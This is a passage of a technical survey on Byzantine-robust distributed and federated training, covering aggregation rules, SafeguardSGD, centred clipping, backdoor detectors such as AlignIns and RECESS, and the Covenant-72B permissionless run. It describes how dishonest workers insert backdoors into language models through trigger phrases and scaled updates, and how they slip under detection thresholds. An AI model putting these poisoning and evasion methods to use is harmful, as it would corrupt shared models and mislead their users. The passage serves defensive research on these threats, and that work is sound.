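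The results leave room for a better rule than MultiKrum. Bareilles and colleagues prove that κ is at least m/(n − 2m) for every aggregation rule. For MultiKrum with k = n − m, they prove a lower limit four times as high if fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. Their formulas give the following ranges for 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine. The last column gives square roots, which express the worst error as a multiple of the typical distance between an honest gradient and the honest average.

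| Rule | κ | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | at least 0.44 | at least 0.67 |
| MultiKrum with k = 39 | 1.78 to 5.35 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Krum | 1.79 to 8.42 | 1.3 to 2.9 |

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gave the earlier upper bound for Krum, which is 8.67 in this case. The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so the proofs do not establish which has the smaller worst-case error. Bareilles and colleagues leave as an open question what the coefficients of the trimmed mean and the median are.

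The proof for MultiKrum assumes that a majority of workers are honest and that the server knows an upper limit on the number of Byzantine ones. It does not assume that honest gradients follow a normal distribution. The coefficient κ can be used to derive a guarantee that training approaches a minimum of the honest workers' loss, up to an error proportional to κ. This guarantee covers only the loss, so it does not rule out a backdoor.

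The lower limit applies to every rule that combines the gradients of a single step, so in the worst case an attacker who controls 12 of 51 workers can move the result by two thirds of the typical honest deviation. Later methods such as SafeguardSGD therefore also use the workers' gradients from earlier steps.

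## SafeguardSGD: comparing workers' gradients over many steps

Krum and the trimmed mean miss small shifts in the gradients, but these shifts do much damage only if a Byzantine worker repeats them in the same direction for many steps. A server that records what each worker sends can therefore detect them.

### Noise cancels and bias adds up

Consider a single parameter, and measure every deviation from the true gradient in standard deviations of the honest noise. If errors at different steps are independent, an honest worker's errors over T steps typically add up to about √T. A worker that adds a constant bias b accumulates b·T. Suppose the server raises an alarm when a worker's total exceeds 4√T in either direction. With normally distributed noise, an honest total lies beyond that threshold at a given step with a probability of about 1 in 16,000. A bias of 0.1 then builds up as follows:

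| Steps | Typical honest total | Threshold | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

The bias reaches the threshold after 1,600 steps. In general this takes (4/b)² steps, so a bias of 0.01 takes 160,000.

The server does not know the true gradient, but it can compare the workers with one another. They all compute their gradients at the same parameters, so every worker's total includes the true gradient, which cancels when the server subtracts one total from another.

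### Two running totals per worker

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, built a training method called SafeguardSGD on this idea. The server keeps two running totals of each worker's gradients, one over a short window of steps and one over a longer window. When a window ends, its totals restart from zero. At every step, the server

- finds a reference worker for each window, whose total lies within a distance R of the totals of more than half of all workers;
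- permanently removes any worker whose total is more than 2R from the reference worker's total;
- updates the model with the average of the gradients it has just received.

R grows with the square root of the window's length and is large enough that all honest workers' totals almost certainly lie within R of one another.

Honest workers are not removed even if the reference worker is Byzantine. Fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, so the majority whose totals lie within R of the reference worker's total includes at least one honest worker. Every other honest total lies within R of that honest worker's total, and therefore within 2R of the reference worker's.

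SafeguardSGD removes a worker one step late, after the server has already used the offending gradient. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, exploited this by making four of ten workers send random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 million. SafeguardSGD removed the workers, but the model never recovered. This gap is easy to close with a further check that rejects gradients far from the majority, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out.

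Window length is harder to choose. In the one-parameter example, a window of 2,500 steps never catches a bias below 0.08 because the total restarts before it reaches the threshold, so a worker can repeat the same bias in every window. But a very long window lets a worker behave honestly for most of the run and concentrate its allowed deviation in a short period. Allen-Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this on ByzantineSGD, an earlier method that adds up deviations over the entire run. Four of ten workers multiplied their gradients by −5 for five passes over the data and were honest the rest of the time. Their total deviation was no larger than an honest worker's, yet the model's accuracy fell to about that of random guessing.

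### What the theorem guarantees

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that SafeguardSGD gets close to a local minimum of the loss. With n workers, a share α of them Byzantine, and d parameters, the number of steps is roughly

(α² + 1/n) · d · (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / ε⁴

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the accuracy that the engineer wants. For at least a fixed share of the steps, the gradient is then no longer than ε and the loss has almost no downward curvature in any direction. The condition on curvature rules out saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. Someone who wants only a small gradient needs just one window, and the factor d disappears.

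Byzantine workers slow training by increasing the first bracket. With 51 workers, it is 0.020 if all are honest and 0.075 if 12 are Byzantine, so training takes nearly four times as many steps. But ε can be arbitrarily small, whereas Krum's guarantee no longer holds once the gradient becomes small compared with the noise.

The proof assumes that:

- fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, and they remain the same ones;
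- honest workers draw their batches from the same data, so their gradients are correct on average;
- no honest gradient is more than a fixed distance from the true one;
- the loss and its curvature change smoothly with the parameters.

Karimireddy and colleagues object that a fixed limit on the noise excludes even the normal distribution. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply that the result still holds, with extra logarithmic factors, if large errors are rare enough. This condition covers normal noise, but not distributions in which extreme gradients are fairly common.

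### Experiments with four Byzantine workers out of ten

The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With only the six honest workers, it reached 91.7% accuracy. They compared SafeguardSGD with Krum, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all gradients) and Zeno, which scores each gradient by how much it lowers the loss on a few examples. They tested Krum with only three Byzantine workers, the most it can tolerate among ten.

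| What the Byzantine workers sent | SafeguardSGD | Krum | Geometric median | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients shifted by 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8% | 22.4% | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 70.9% | 59.7% | 22.4% |
| Gradients from 1,000 steps earlier | 91.4% | 79.3% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Gradients computed with wrong labels | 92.4% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 91.7% |
| Reversed gradients at 60% of their length | 89.3% | 28.7% | 23.1% | 74.5% |

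Within 150 steps, SafeguardSGD caught all four workers using the small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough*. After 100 steps, honest workers' totals were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while Byzantine workers' totals were at least 12.5 from any honest total. This roughly matches the expected drift. In each parameter, two honest totals should differ by about √200, or 14 standard deviations, and an honest and a shifted total by about √(100 + 30²), or 32.

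SafeguardSGD's margin over the older rules is partly due to their weakness on this task. With reversed gradients, a plain average of all ten workers' gradients reached 81.4%, better than every older rule in the table.

SafeguardSGD caught none of the workers that sent old gradients or used wrong labels, though neither attack did any harm. The last attack in the table, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed to stay just below the thresholds, also went undetected, and it lowered accuracy from 68% to 60% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. When workers sent the reversed gradients at 70% of their length, the gradients sometimes crossed a threshold, so the server removed some of the workers and most of the lost accuracy returned. The theorem shows that undetected workers cannot stop training from converging eventually, but they can still lower accuracy in a run of ordinary length.

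### Why the server must remember who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a rule using only the current step's gradients cannot guarantee arbitrarily accurate training, by constructing two training problems that such a rule cannot distinguish. A version with 100 workers and a single parameter x illustrates the proof.

In one problem, every worker is honest and the loss is x²/2 − 0.2x, which is lowest at x = 0.2. At each step, a worker sends x − 5 with 4% probability and x otherwise. The average is x − 0.2, the correct slope.

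In the other problem, the loss is x²/2, which is lowest at zero. The 76 honest workers always send x. The other 24 are Byzantine, and at each step about four of them send x − 5.

Either way, the server receives about 96 copies of x and four of x − 5. Whatever value it settles on is at least 0.1 away from one of the two minima, and further steps don't help. A server that records who sent each gradient can easily tell the two problems apart. If all the workers are honest, each sends x − 5 about once in 25 steps. Otherwise, 24 workers send it about once in six steps and the rest never do.

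In general, the remaining error is proportional to the share of Byzantine workers and to the variance of the honest gradients. The result applies to any rule whose output stays the same when the workers' names are shuffled at every step. AdamW's running averages therefore don't help if the server computes them from the combined gradients, which don't show which worker sent what. The theorem proves only that methods without history cannot eliminate the error in the worst case, although Karimireddy and colleagues write that such methods will diverge.

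Memory is necessary here because gradients are noisy. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) studies workers that compute exact gradients over all their data. In that setting, if the loss has a single minimum, gradient descent with a good aggregation rule reaches the lowest possible error, up to a constant factor, without tracking workers' identities.

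### Momentum with centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a method that works without identifying the Byzantine workers. Each worker sends the server a running average of its own gradients, called its momentum, which is computed like AdamW's m. With a weight of β = 0.99 on the old average at each step, the momentum covers roughly the last 100 gradients, and independent noise shrinks to about a fourteenth of its size. A constant shift keeps its full size, so a shift of one standard deviation in a single gradient is about 14 standard deviations in the momentum.

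The server combines the momentums by centred clipping. It subtracts the previous step's result from each worker's momentum and shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ. It then adds the average of these differences to the previous result. Suppose the previous result was 10 and τ is 2. Five honest workers send 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11, and a Byzantine worker sends −650. A plain average would be −100. With clipping, the honest differences cancel and the Byzantine difference is shortened from −660 to −2, so the result is 10 − 2/6, or about 9.7.

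Unlike Krum, clipping doesn't discard unusual honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with no Byzantine workers, but half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. With Krum, the geometric median or a median for each parameter, the model learned only the two most common digits and its accuracy never exceeded 75%, while centred clipping was unaffected by the imbalance.

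Their theorem covers momentum combined with any aggregation rule whose error stays in proportion to the honest variation. Over T steps, the average squared length of the gradient is at most about

√(σ² · (1/n + α) / T)

where σ² is the variance of honest gradients. This goes to zero as T grows, provided that β moves closer to 1 in longer runs. The proof needs only a limit on the variance, which is a weaker assumption than SafeguardSGD's, but it doesn't rule out ending at a saddle point.

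The original proof for centred clipping holds for at most 10% Byzantine workers and contains a constant of 4,000, which the researchers did not try to reduce. Gaucher and colleagues have since proved a much better bound for a closely related rule. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, this rule's robustness coefficient κ is at most 1.6, while MultiKrum's is at least 1.78, so this rule is better than MultiKrum in the worst case.

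### Running averages in current training methods

Two papers from 2026 test running averages on language models and newer optimisers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) keeps the workers' momentum and a robust aggregation rule but uses Muon to compute the final update. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, an image classifier trained this way did better than with the other optimisers tested. The strongest attack in the main comparison still lowered its average accuracy from 88% to 74%, and its accuracy on the worst class from 72% to 25%. In a separate test, an attacker who could try four false gradients on the aggregation rule before choosing one lowered average accuracy to 36.5%.

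*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which each worker holds only some of a model's layers. Workers pass intermediate results to one another, and trusted machines between them compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. When the researchers replaced the running average with the current step's average in a language model with 600 million parameters, 77% of the flagged workers were honest, and the final loss rose from 3.83 to 6.25. In a model with four billion parameters, SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers and kept the loss at 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

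SENTINEL missed every worker that reversed the signs of between 1% and 30% of the values in its gradients, which raised the smaller model's loss from 3.82 to as much as 3.99. Unlike SafeguardSGD, SENTINEL does not add up each worker's deviations over time. It tracks what normal results look like, so a small constant bias never accumulates into one large enough to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a drifting attack, and SENTINEL caught it every time. However, that attack was strong enough to double the loss in unprotected training, so the result is weak evidence about slower drift.

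### A converged model can contain a backdoor

Like MultiKrum's guarantee, all of these concern only the training loss, so they can hold whatever the value of v in the earlier example.

SafeguardSGD only loosely limits how fast a worker can change v. Suppose a model has a million other parameters, each with one unit of honest noise per step. Over a window of 2,500 steps, the totals of two honest workers then differ by about 71,000 units. A Byzantine worker could send the true gradient for every other parameter and add 20 units to v at every step, and its total would still be within that distance of an honest one. If the defense had no memory, the same worker could add about 1,000 units per step. The window therefore reduces the shift a worker can add per step by a factor of 50, the square root of the window's length. The trimmed mean has no memory but checks each parameter separately, so it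 would discard the 20 units at every step. It still lets through shifts within the honest variation, and these add up in any parameter where honest gradients vary.

None of the attacks in the SafeguardSGD experiments tried to insert a backdoor. The wrong-label result is still cause for concern, because 40% of the workers trained on false labels throughout the run and the server removed none of them. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors an open challenge, "orthogonal" to the attacks they study.

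### Workers need lasting identities

Removing a worker achieves little if it can return under another name. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that if different workers can be Byzantine at every step, the lower limit they had derived on the error applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance, which is impossible in a network of anonymous contributors.

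Occasional changes are less of a problem. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a version of SafeguardSGD that readmits all workers at the end of each window, and it remained accurate under the small-shift attack. This version also lets workers that were only temporarily faulty rejoin, but any changes in identity must happen between windows. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) presents a method that allows changes at any time. Workers occasionally compute gradients on much larger batches, so the server needs less history to reduce the noise. Ignoring constants, in a run of a million steps SafeguardSGD's longer window would cover about 5,600 steps, the momentum method's average about 1,000, and the newer method's history about 20. The newer method converges almost as fast as methods for fixed identities if changes occur in no more than about √T of a run's T steps,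 or 1,000 in a million.

In many systems only some workers take part in each step, so Byzantine workers may by chance be the majority of those taking part. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that clipping the differences between successive gradients can protect training even then.

Honest workers with different data are a more serious problem for methods that use history. If a worker's data pulls its gradient 0.1 units away from the others' at every step, its total crosses the threshold after 1,600 steps, just as a deliberately biased worker's would. Malinovsky and colleagues prove a similar limit for momentum, which reduces random noise but not lasting differences between workers' data.

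## Federated learning: honest participants with different data

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that never leaves its owners' devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists several uses, including next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at WeBank. Hospitals can use it to train on patient records that they are not allowed to share.

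In each round, the server sends the current model to some or all of the participants, who take the place of the workers in the previous sections. Each participant trains the model for many steps on its own data and sends back only the total change in the parameters, called a pseudo-gradient. The server averages the pseudo-gradients and adds the result to the model. Because the server has no access to the data, it cannot check a pseudo-gradient by recomputing it and can only judge whether it resembles honest ones.

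### Unusual data and false alarms

Krum and similar distance-based rules rely on honest gradients differing only by chance, but in federated learning the differences persist from round to round. A phone whose owner writes in a regional dialect sends an unusual pseudo-gradient in every round, and larger batches don't bring it closer to those from other phones.

Suppose 21 honest participants each send one number, and eleven send 1 while ten send −1. The average is about 0.05, but the median is 1 and Krum also picks 1, so both rules ignore the data of ten participants, round after round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give a similar example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, then test the effect on handwritten digits, with 20 honest workers, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. When every worker had the same mix of digits, Krum reached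 98.0% accuracy and the median for each parameter reached 97.7%. When different workers had different digits, accuracy fell to 89.9% and 80.4% because the rules discarded honest work, while a plain average stayed at 98.8%.

Dishonest participants can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. In another test, five of 25 workers copied one honest worker, which gave that worker's data six times its normal weight. With Krum, accuracy fell to 37.3%, compared with 90.4% under the same attack when all workers had the same kind of data. A server might notice exact duplicates, but slight changes would disguise them. Any similarity test that rejected the altered copies would also reject the honest original.

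To reduce the differences between honest inputs, Karimireddy and colleagues sort the workers into random groups, average the gradients within each group and apply the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the typical squared difference between honest inputs. But a dishonest worker spoils its whole group's average, so two dishonest workers out of 20 can affect two of the ten groups.

### A backdoor from a single participant

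*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed how much one participant can influence the shared model when the server uses a plain average. The attacker controlled the participant's data, its training procedure and the update it sent, but not the server or anyone else's device.

One experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them chosen at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. The other experiment trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted this model to suggest a chosen word after a certain phrase. In both experiments, the attacker trained a model on the normal task and the backdoor together, then enlarged its pseudo-gradient so it would survive the averaging.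 The training could also include a penalty for looking unusual to a detector.

One dishonest participant in one round could insert a backdoor that immediately worked almost every time, without reducing accuracy on the normal task. An attacker who controlled eight of about 80,000 Reddit users, or 0.01%, kept the backdoor's average success at 50% over 100 rounds. Planting false data without altering the training took far more participants. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000.

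How long a backdoor lasted depended on its trigger phrase and when it was inserted. Even a weak backdoor, triggered by a common phrase, still worked more than 20 rounds after a single attack. In runs of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted very early soon disappeared, while those inserted after about 1,000 rounds, when the model was converging, tended to last a long time. Word embeddings made up 94% of the model's parameters, and honest training rarely changes the embeddings for a rare phrase, so they are much like v in the earlier example.

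Comparing pseudo-gradients would not have solved the problem. In a test with 1,000 participants, the honest updates were so scattered that Krum was very likely to select a backdoored model close to the current one, even if the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of participants. Replacing the average with a median lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

### AlignIns: comparing directions

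Xu, Zhang and Hu developed a detector, AlignIns, that examines direction instead of distance. They describe it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025). For every pseudo-gradient, the server computes two numbers:

- the cosine similarity between the pseudo-gradient and the model's current parameters, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed;
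- the share of the pseudo-gradient's largest entries that have the majority sign. The server finds the most common sign for each parameter across all participants, then checks the 30% of entries with the largest absolute values. If there are three such entries, 4, −3 and 2, and the majority signs are plus, minus and minus, the share is two thirds.

A participant that trains for a backdoor as well as the normal task should stand out on at least one of these numbers, even if its pseudo-gradient has a normal length. The server rejects any participant more than one standard deviation from the median on either number. It then shortens any remaining pseudo-gradient that is longer than the median length, and averages all the remaining ones.

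Xu and colleagues do not report how many dishonest participants AlignIns catches or how many honest ones it rejects. The cut-off suggests a high false alarm rate. If both numbers followed a normal distribution, each check would reject about 32% of honest participants, and the two together would reject about 53% if they were independent. Because the cut-off depends on the spread among the participants, the server also rejects somebody in almost every round, even when everyone is honest.

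A false alarm does little harm here because the participant only misses a round, but frequent false alarms can lower the model's accuracy. The accuracy without an attack therefore indirectly measures the harm they do. The experiments used 20 participants, four of them dishonest in the attacks. The last two columns show how often the backdoor worked when half of the dishonest participants' data contained the trigger.

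| Dataset and participants' data | Accuracy without attack, plain average | Accuracy without attack, AlignIns | Backdoor success, plain average | Backdoor success, AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 89.5% | 88.6% | 67.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, different | 85.1% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, similar | 64.3% | 63.5% | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100, different | 63.3% | 59.2% | 99.6% | 0.5% |

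On CIFAR-100, the loss of accuracy grows from less than one percentage point to about four when participants have different data. The backdoor almost never works in any of the four cases, but the direction checks are only part of the reason. When Xu and colleagues switched off the final shortening step on CIFAR-10 and left both checks on, the backdoor succeeded 2.0% of the time with similar data and 47% of the time with different data. They did not test the shortening step alone, so it is unclear how much the direction checks add to it.

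Loosening the cut-off to two standard deviations would reduce false alarms, with each check rejecting only about 5% of honest participants under a normal distribution. But Xu and colleagues found that this change raised the backdoor's success from 1.7% to 57.5% on CIFAR-10 when participants had different data. Tightening the cut-off can also help an attacker. When the attack kept the dishonest model close to the current one, halving only the cosine-similarity cut-off raised the backdoor's success from 2.3% to 63.6%, possibly because the stricter check removed more honest participants than dishonest ones. On CIFAR-100, the cut-off made little difference.

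The researchers also tested two attackers who knew about the detector. One copied the signs of an honest pseudo-gradient, and the other copied the majority signs. AlignIns stopped both, the second because perfect agreement with the majority is itself unusual. But both attacks targeted only the sign check, so the results are little evidence of how AlignIns would handle an attacker who trains a model to pass both checks at once, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with other detectors.

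### RECESS: testing participants with a chosen query

A server can also compare each participant with its own past behaviour. In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the server tests a participant by taking its last pseudo-gradient, scaling it to length 1, altering its direction slightly and sending it back as though it were the average of everyone's contributions. The participant applies it, trains as usual and responds. An honest participant with unusual data should keep moving towards that data, whereas an attacker that computes its response to do the most damage should change direction abruptly.

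The server scores each response by

abnormality = −(cosine similarity between test and response) / (length of response)

and subtracts a tenth of this from the participant's trust score, which starts at 1. Participants with higher trust count for more in the average, and at zero the server excludes them. A single odd response therefore does little harm to an honest participant.

Yan and colleagues' formula can give a larger attack a lower abnormality score. For a response in exactly the opposite direction to the test, the abnormality is 1 at length 1 but only 0.1 at length 10. They want longer responses to look more suspicious, and the formula achieves this as long as the response points roughly the same way as the test.

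RECESS still did well in the experiments, which used attacks on overall accuracy. On handwriting images divided by writer, it reached 82.3% accuracy without an attack, practically the same as a plain average, while Krum reached only 68.6%. Accuracy never fell below 77% when 20% of participants were dishonest. An attacker who tried to recognise the tests and behave honestly during them did more damage, reducing accuracy to 34.6% at the lowest of four testing frequencies. Only frequent testing brought it back to 80.1%.

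The case for RECESS is weaker against backdoors. A participant who actually trains on data containing a trigger keeps pushing the model to fit the same data, as an honest outlier does, so its responses may be just as consistent. Yan and colleagues suggest that additional strategies could help with such attacks.

Other methods learn in advance how honest updates vary. In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) build a statistical profile from opening rounds that they assume are free of attackers. If attackers are present in those rounds, the profile may include dishonest behaviour.

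### Limits on any detector

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when honest participants have different data, no aggregation rule can avoid some error in the worst case. The squared error is then at least of the order δ·ρ², where δ is the share of dishonest participants and ρ² is the typical squared difference between two honest gradients. Their method of random groups achieves this order, so other rules can improve on it only by a constant factor.

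A variant of the earlier example with 100 workers shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose that 90 of 100 participants have the loss x²/2 and send the gradient x, while the other ten always send x − 5. If those ten are honest, their loss is (x − 5)²/2, and the right answer is x = 0.5, where the average loss of all 100 is lowest. If they are dishonest, the right answer is x = 0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any value it chooses is at least 0.25 away from one of the two answers. Records of who sent what resolved the earlier example, but here those records are also the same in both cases.

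The limit disappears in some cases, such as when the model is large enough to fit everyone's data perfectly. All honest gradients are then zero at the same point, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach it.

Mishra (2025), in *Spectral Sentinel*, claims a much sharper limit. The method arranges the participants' gradients in a matrix and examines the eigenvalues of their covariance, which measure how much the gradients vary in different directions. For a large matrix of independent random entries with the same distribution, the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts the range of these eigenvalues, and Mishra treats departures from it as signs of tampering. One theorem states that for every detector that uses only gradients, reliable detection is possible when

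σ²·f² < 0.25

and impossible otherwise. Here σ² is the variance of honest gradients in each parameter. The paper defines f as the share of dishonest participants in one place and as their number in another.

The proof is three sentences long and does not support the theorem. Its argument is that above the threshold, attackers can match the mean and variance of honest gradients, and that this makes detection impossible. But distributions with the same mean and variance can be easy to tell apart. A fair coin that gives 1 or −1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, yet a single value of 0.3 rules out the coin. The proof also does not derive the number 0.25.

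The threshold also depends on the units. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies σ² by 100, which can raise σ²·f² from 0.01 to 1, across the supposed limit. Yet detection is no harder, because the server could divide every gradient by ten. The theorem also conflicts with the example of the 100 participants below the threshold, because rescaling that example can make σ²·f² as small as one likes while the two cases remain indistinguishable.

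The Marchenko-Pastur law is an unsafe baseline for federated learning. Mishra assumes only that honest gradients have bounded variance, but the law requires much stronger assumptions. If half the participants write in one language and half in another, their gradients vary strongly along one direction, which can produce an unusually large eigenvalue without any tampering.

Mishra reports detection rates of 96% to 98% and a false alarm rate of 2% when between 10% and 49% of participants are dishonest. These results are good, but they cover values of σ²·f² only up to 0.0556. In a separate graph, detection falls from 97% to 45% at the threshold. Mishra also reports 82.5% detection beyond the threshold after adding random noise, even though noise increases σ² and should, according to the theorem, make detection harder. Mishra has not proved that a sharp threshold exists for every detector and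 every kind of data, although such thresholds do exist in random matrix theory for particular statistical models.

### How many participants an attacker can control

Most experiments with these detectors assume that a fifth or more of the participants are dishonest. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for systems with millions of users. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its participants would be 250 million phones. The researchers estimate that an attacker could corrupt the data of at most 0.1% of participants and take full control of at most 0.01%. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each. The attacker would also have to keep them running undetected.

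The server usually selects only a small sample of participants for each round. If 0.01% of participants are dishonest and the server selects 50 per round, about one round in 200 includes a dishonest participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that try to lower overall accuracy, and found that a simple limit on the length of each pseudo-gradient kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point even with 1% of participants dishonest. More elaborate rules such as MultiKrum did no better at realistic shares of dishonest participants. A plain average was less safe than the paper's summary suggests. When attackers fully controlled 0.01% of participants, accuracy on handwriting fell by about ten points according to the introduction and two according to the results section.

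The study leaves out backdoors, so none of this settles the matter for them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight Reddit users, also 0.01% of the participants, succeeded half the time when there was no limit on the length of updates. With a limit and a little added noise, the attacker needed about 5% of the 1,000 participants in a round, and even then only some of the phrases worked. If dishonest participants made up 0.01% of the total, random selection would almost never put that many in one round. Tighter limits stopped the backdoor altogether but also made the model much less accurate.

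Dishonest participants can still change the model slowly under a length limit. Suppose the server averages 1,000 pseudo-gradients per round and limits each to a length of 15. One dishonest participant can then move a parameter like v by 0.015 in a round. If 0.01% of participants are dishonest, one takes part about every ten rounds, and v can move by 0.5 in roughly 330 rounds.

The estimates apply to phones and similar devices. In a group of 20 hospitals, a single dishonest one makes up 5% of the participants, and every hospital takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make such an attack unlikely, but this is their judgement about institutions, not a result of their experiments. They also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, which is harder when anonymous contributors train a large model over the internet.

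### Privacy hides individual pseudo-gradients

A pseudo-gradient can reveal a lot about the data it was computed from. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, pairs of participants agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two participants want to send 2 and 5 and their secret number is 40, the server receives 42 and −35. The sum is still 7, but neither number alone reveals anything about the original value.

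Secure aggregation also hides dishonest participants. Krum, AlignIns, RECESS and ordinary length limits all need individual pseudo-gradients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that under secure aggregation the server can neither detect an abnormal contribution nor find out who sent it, and in 2018 they called combining it with anomaly detection a difficult open problem. A length limit is one of the easier checks to reconcile with privacy. A participant can in principle prove cryptographically that its pseudo-gradient is short enough without revealing it, but proving that it came from honest training on real data is much harder.

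## Covenant-72B: accepting updates from anonymous contributors

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained by people nobody had vetted. Anyone with enough hardware could register on a public blockchain, download the model, train it and upload a pseudo-gradient in return for tokens worth money. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, call this the largest training run of its kind. The participants trained mostly on public web text, so there was no private data to protect, and the system could test individual pseudo-gradients before using them.

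### The training run

Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In every round, a participant ran 30 AdamW steps on about 12 million tokens, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. To make the pseudo-gradients small enough for ordinary internet connections, the participants' software sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries, rounded each to two bits, and carried the unsent remainder over to the next round. The run lasted about 6,200 rounds and covered 1.1 trillion tokens.

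On average, 24.4 participants submitted a pseudo-gradient each round, and the system used 16.9 of these submissions, with a cap of 20. At least 70 different accounts contributed. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because accounts can change hands. But one person can also hold several accounts, so the true number may be lower than 70.

The table compares the model with two that companies or research groups trained in ordinary data centres.

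| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

The lead on MMLU came from a final training phase on 14 billion tokens of better text, which raised the score from 62.5%. In the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Still, the run did not collapse, even though any participant could have sent anything.

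### How Gauntlet chooses contributions

A system called Gauntlet selects the pseudo-gradients. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. A machine called the validator runs the checks, publishes the list of accepted contributors, and sets their payments.

**Quick checks.** The validator checks that a pseudo-gradient arrived on time and has the right format. Participants also send two parameter values from each tensor (block of parameters) in their copy of the model. In the 2025 version, every update moved each parameter up or down by exactly the step size η, so the validator could estimate how many steps a copy had fallen behind:

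(average difference between the participant's values and the validator's) / η

A result above 3 counted as a failure. The check catches machines that have stopped, respond late or train an outdated model, but a participant who trains nothing can still pass by downloading the current model. Covenant-72B's updates vary in size, so the result no longer translates directly into a number of steps.

**Change in loss.** For a few participants per round, the validator adds a small multiple β of the pseudo-gradient Δ to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of text D:

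score = L(θ, D) − L(θ + β·Δ, D)

Useless or damaging contributions score badly. The scores fluctuate so much between rounds that the validator uses only the participants' ranking within each round. It enters these rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which gives each participant a long-term rating. In a simulation with three participants, the one that trained on twice as much data earned a higher rating than the baseline participant, and the one that had fallen three rounds behind earned a lower rating. Lidin and colleagues did not simulate a malicious participant.

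**Assigned and unassigned data.** All pseudo-gradients are public, so a lazy participant could copy somebody else's and still lower the loss. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own portion of the data in every round. The validator compares the fall in loss on that portion with the fall on random text, and updates a running average:

μ ← γ·μ + (1 − γ)·s

Here s is 1 if the loss fell more on the assigned data and −1 if it fell less. Participants who train on their own portion should have a clearly positive μ, while copiers should have a μ near zero. The check also catches someone who uploads one pseudo-gradient under two names, unless they trained on both portions. It may not catch partial copying, since someone could add a little real training to a copied pseudo-gradient and do well on both measures.

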